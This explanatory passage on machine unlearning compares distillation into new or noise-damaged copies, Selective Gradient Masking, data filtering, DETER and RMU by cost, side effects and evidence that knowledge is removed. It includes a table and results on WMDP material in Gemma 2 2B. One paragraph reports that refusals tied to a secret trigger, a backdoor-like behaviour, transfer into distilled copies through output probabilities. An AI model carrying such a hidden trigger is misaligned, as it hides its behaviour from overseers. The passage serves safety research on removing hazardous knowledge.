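Lee and colleagues tested this with three unlearning methods, on Korean and on multiplication and division. The copies relearned the targeted skill much more slowly than the unlearned models they had imitated. In some cases they were about as slow as a model pretrained on filtered data, as expected if the copies lacked the skill.

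The distilled copy is only as good as the model it imitates. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. Before distillation, the RMU model scored 62% on the addition and subtraction it should have kept and 6.8% on the forbidden operations, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that pushes outputs toward uniform guessing.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Each weight θ becomes

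θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weight to give up and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of −0.5, for example, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.32 − 0.03 = 0.29. Distillation from the undamaged model then repairs the abilities that show in its outputs, and hidden knowledge gets no such repair.

More damage slowed relearning, but repair then took more compute. Even α = 0.2 helped noticeably with Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

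The results were weaker on an existing model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. The method slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little repair, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data.

A model's outputs can also pass on more than they appear to contain. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that a copy can learn memorized facts missing from its training data, because the original model's output probabilities carry traces of them. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), models trained on benchmark questions passed some of the benefit to their copies even when the copies were trained only on sequences of numbers. Refusals tied to a secret trigger transferred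 weakly through generated text but much more strongly through output probabilities, which Lee and colleagues also use.

These results don't contradict Lee and colleagues, because the original models in both studies had learned the material and not unlearned it. But the results mean that a developer should retrain the copy alongside a never-trained control before concluding that the knowledge is absent.

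### Comparing the methods

A developer can also decide in advance where a model will store unwanted knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes Selective Gradient Masking, which steers learning about a chosen subject into designated weights so that the developer can remove them later. In tests on a bilingual model and on biology articles from Wikipedia, it gave a better trade-off than data filtering between removing knowledge of the chosen subject and keeping other knowledge. When the labels missed text on that subject, little of its information leaked into the other weights, whereas with filtering such text trains the whole model.

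The table compares these methods with RMU applied to an ordinary pretrained model.

| Method | Cost | Side effects | Evidence of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | New pretraining run, plus less than 1% for the filter | Little loss of general ability | Strong for the facts tested: chance on cloze questions and no recovery from unrelated text |
| Token filtering | New pretraining run, plus a classifier for every token | Some loss in neighboring subjects | Strong in models up to 1.8 billion parameters: near-chance exam scores and much slower relearning than after RMU |
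| DETER | New pretraining run on filtered data, plus about 2% | Slight general loss, more in biology | Weak: it shows that medicine is costly to learn, not that more of it is gone |
| Distillation into a new network | Training a model from scratch | Depends on the unlearned model | Strong in small models where the copy relearned as slowly as a filtered one |
| Distillation into a damaged copy | 60% to 80% of retraining at the strongest setting | MMLU 4.88% lower on Gemma with little repair | Strong in small models at high damage, weaker on Gemma |
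| Selective Gradient Masking | New pretraining run with some loss of efficiency | Better balance than filtering in two tests | Moderate: it withstood fine-tuning in those tests |
| RMU on a pretrained model | Short fine-tuning run | Depends on strength | Weak: the knowledge returns much faster than a token-filtered model learns it |
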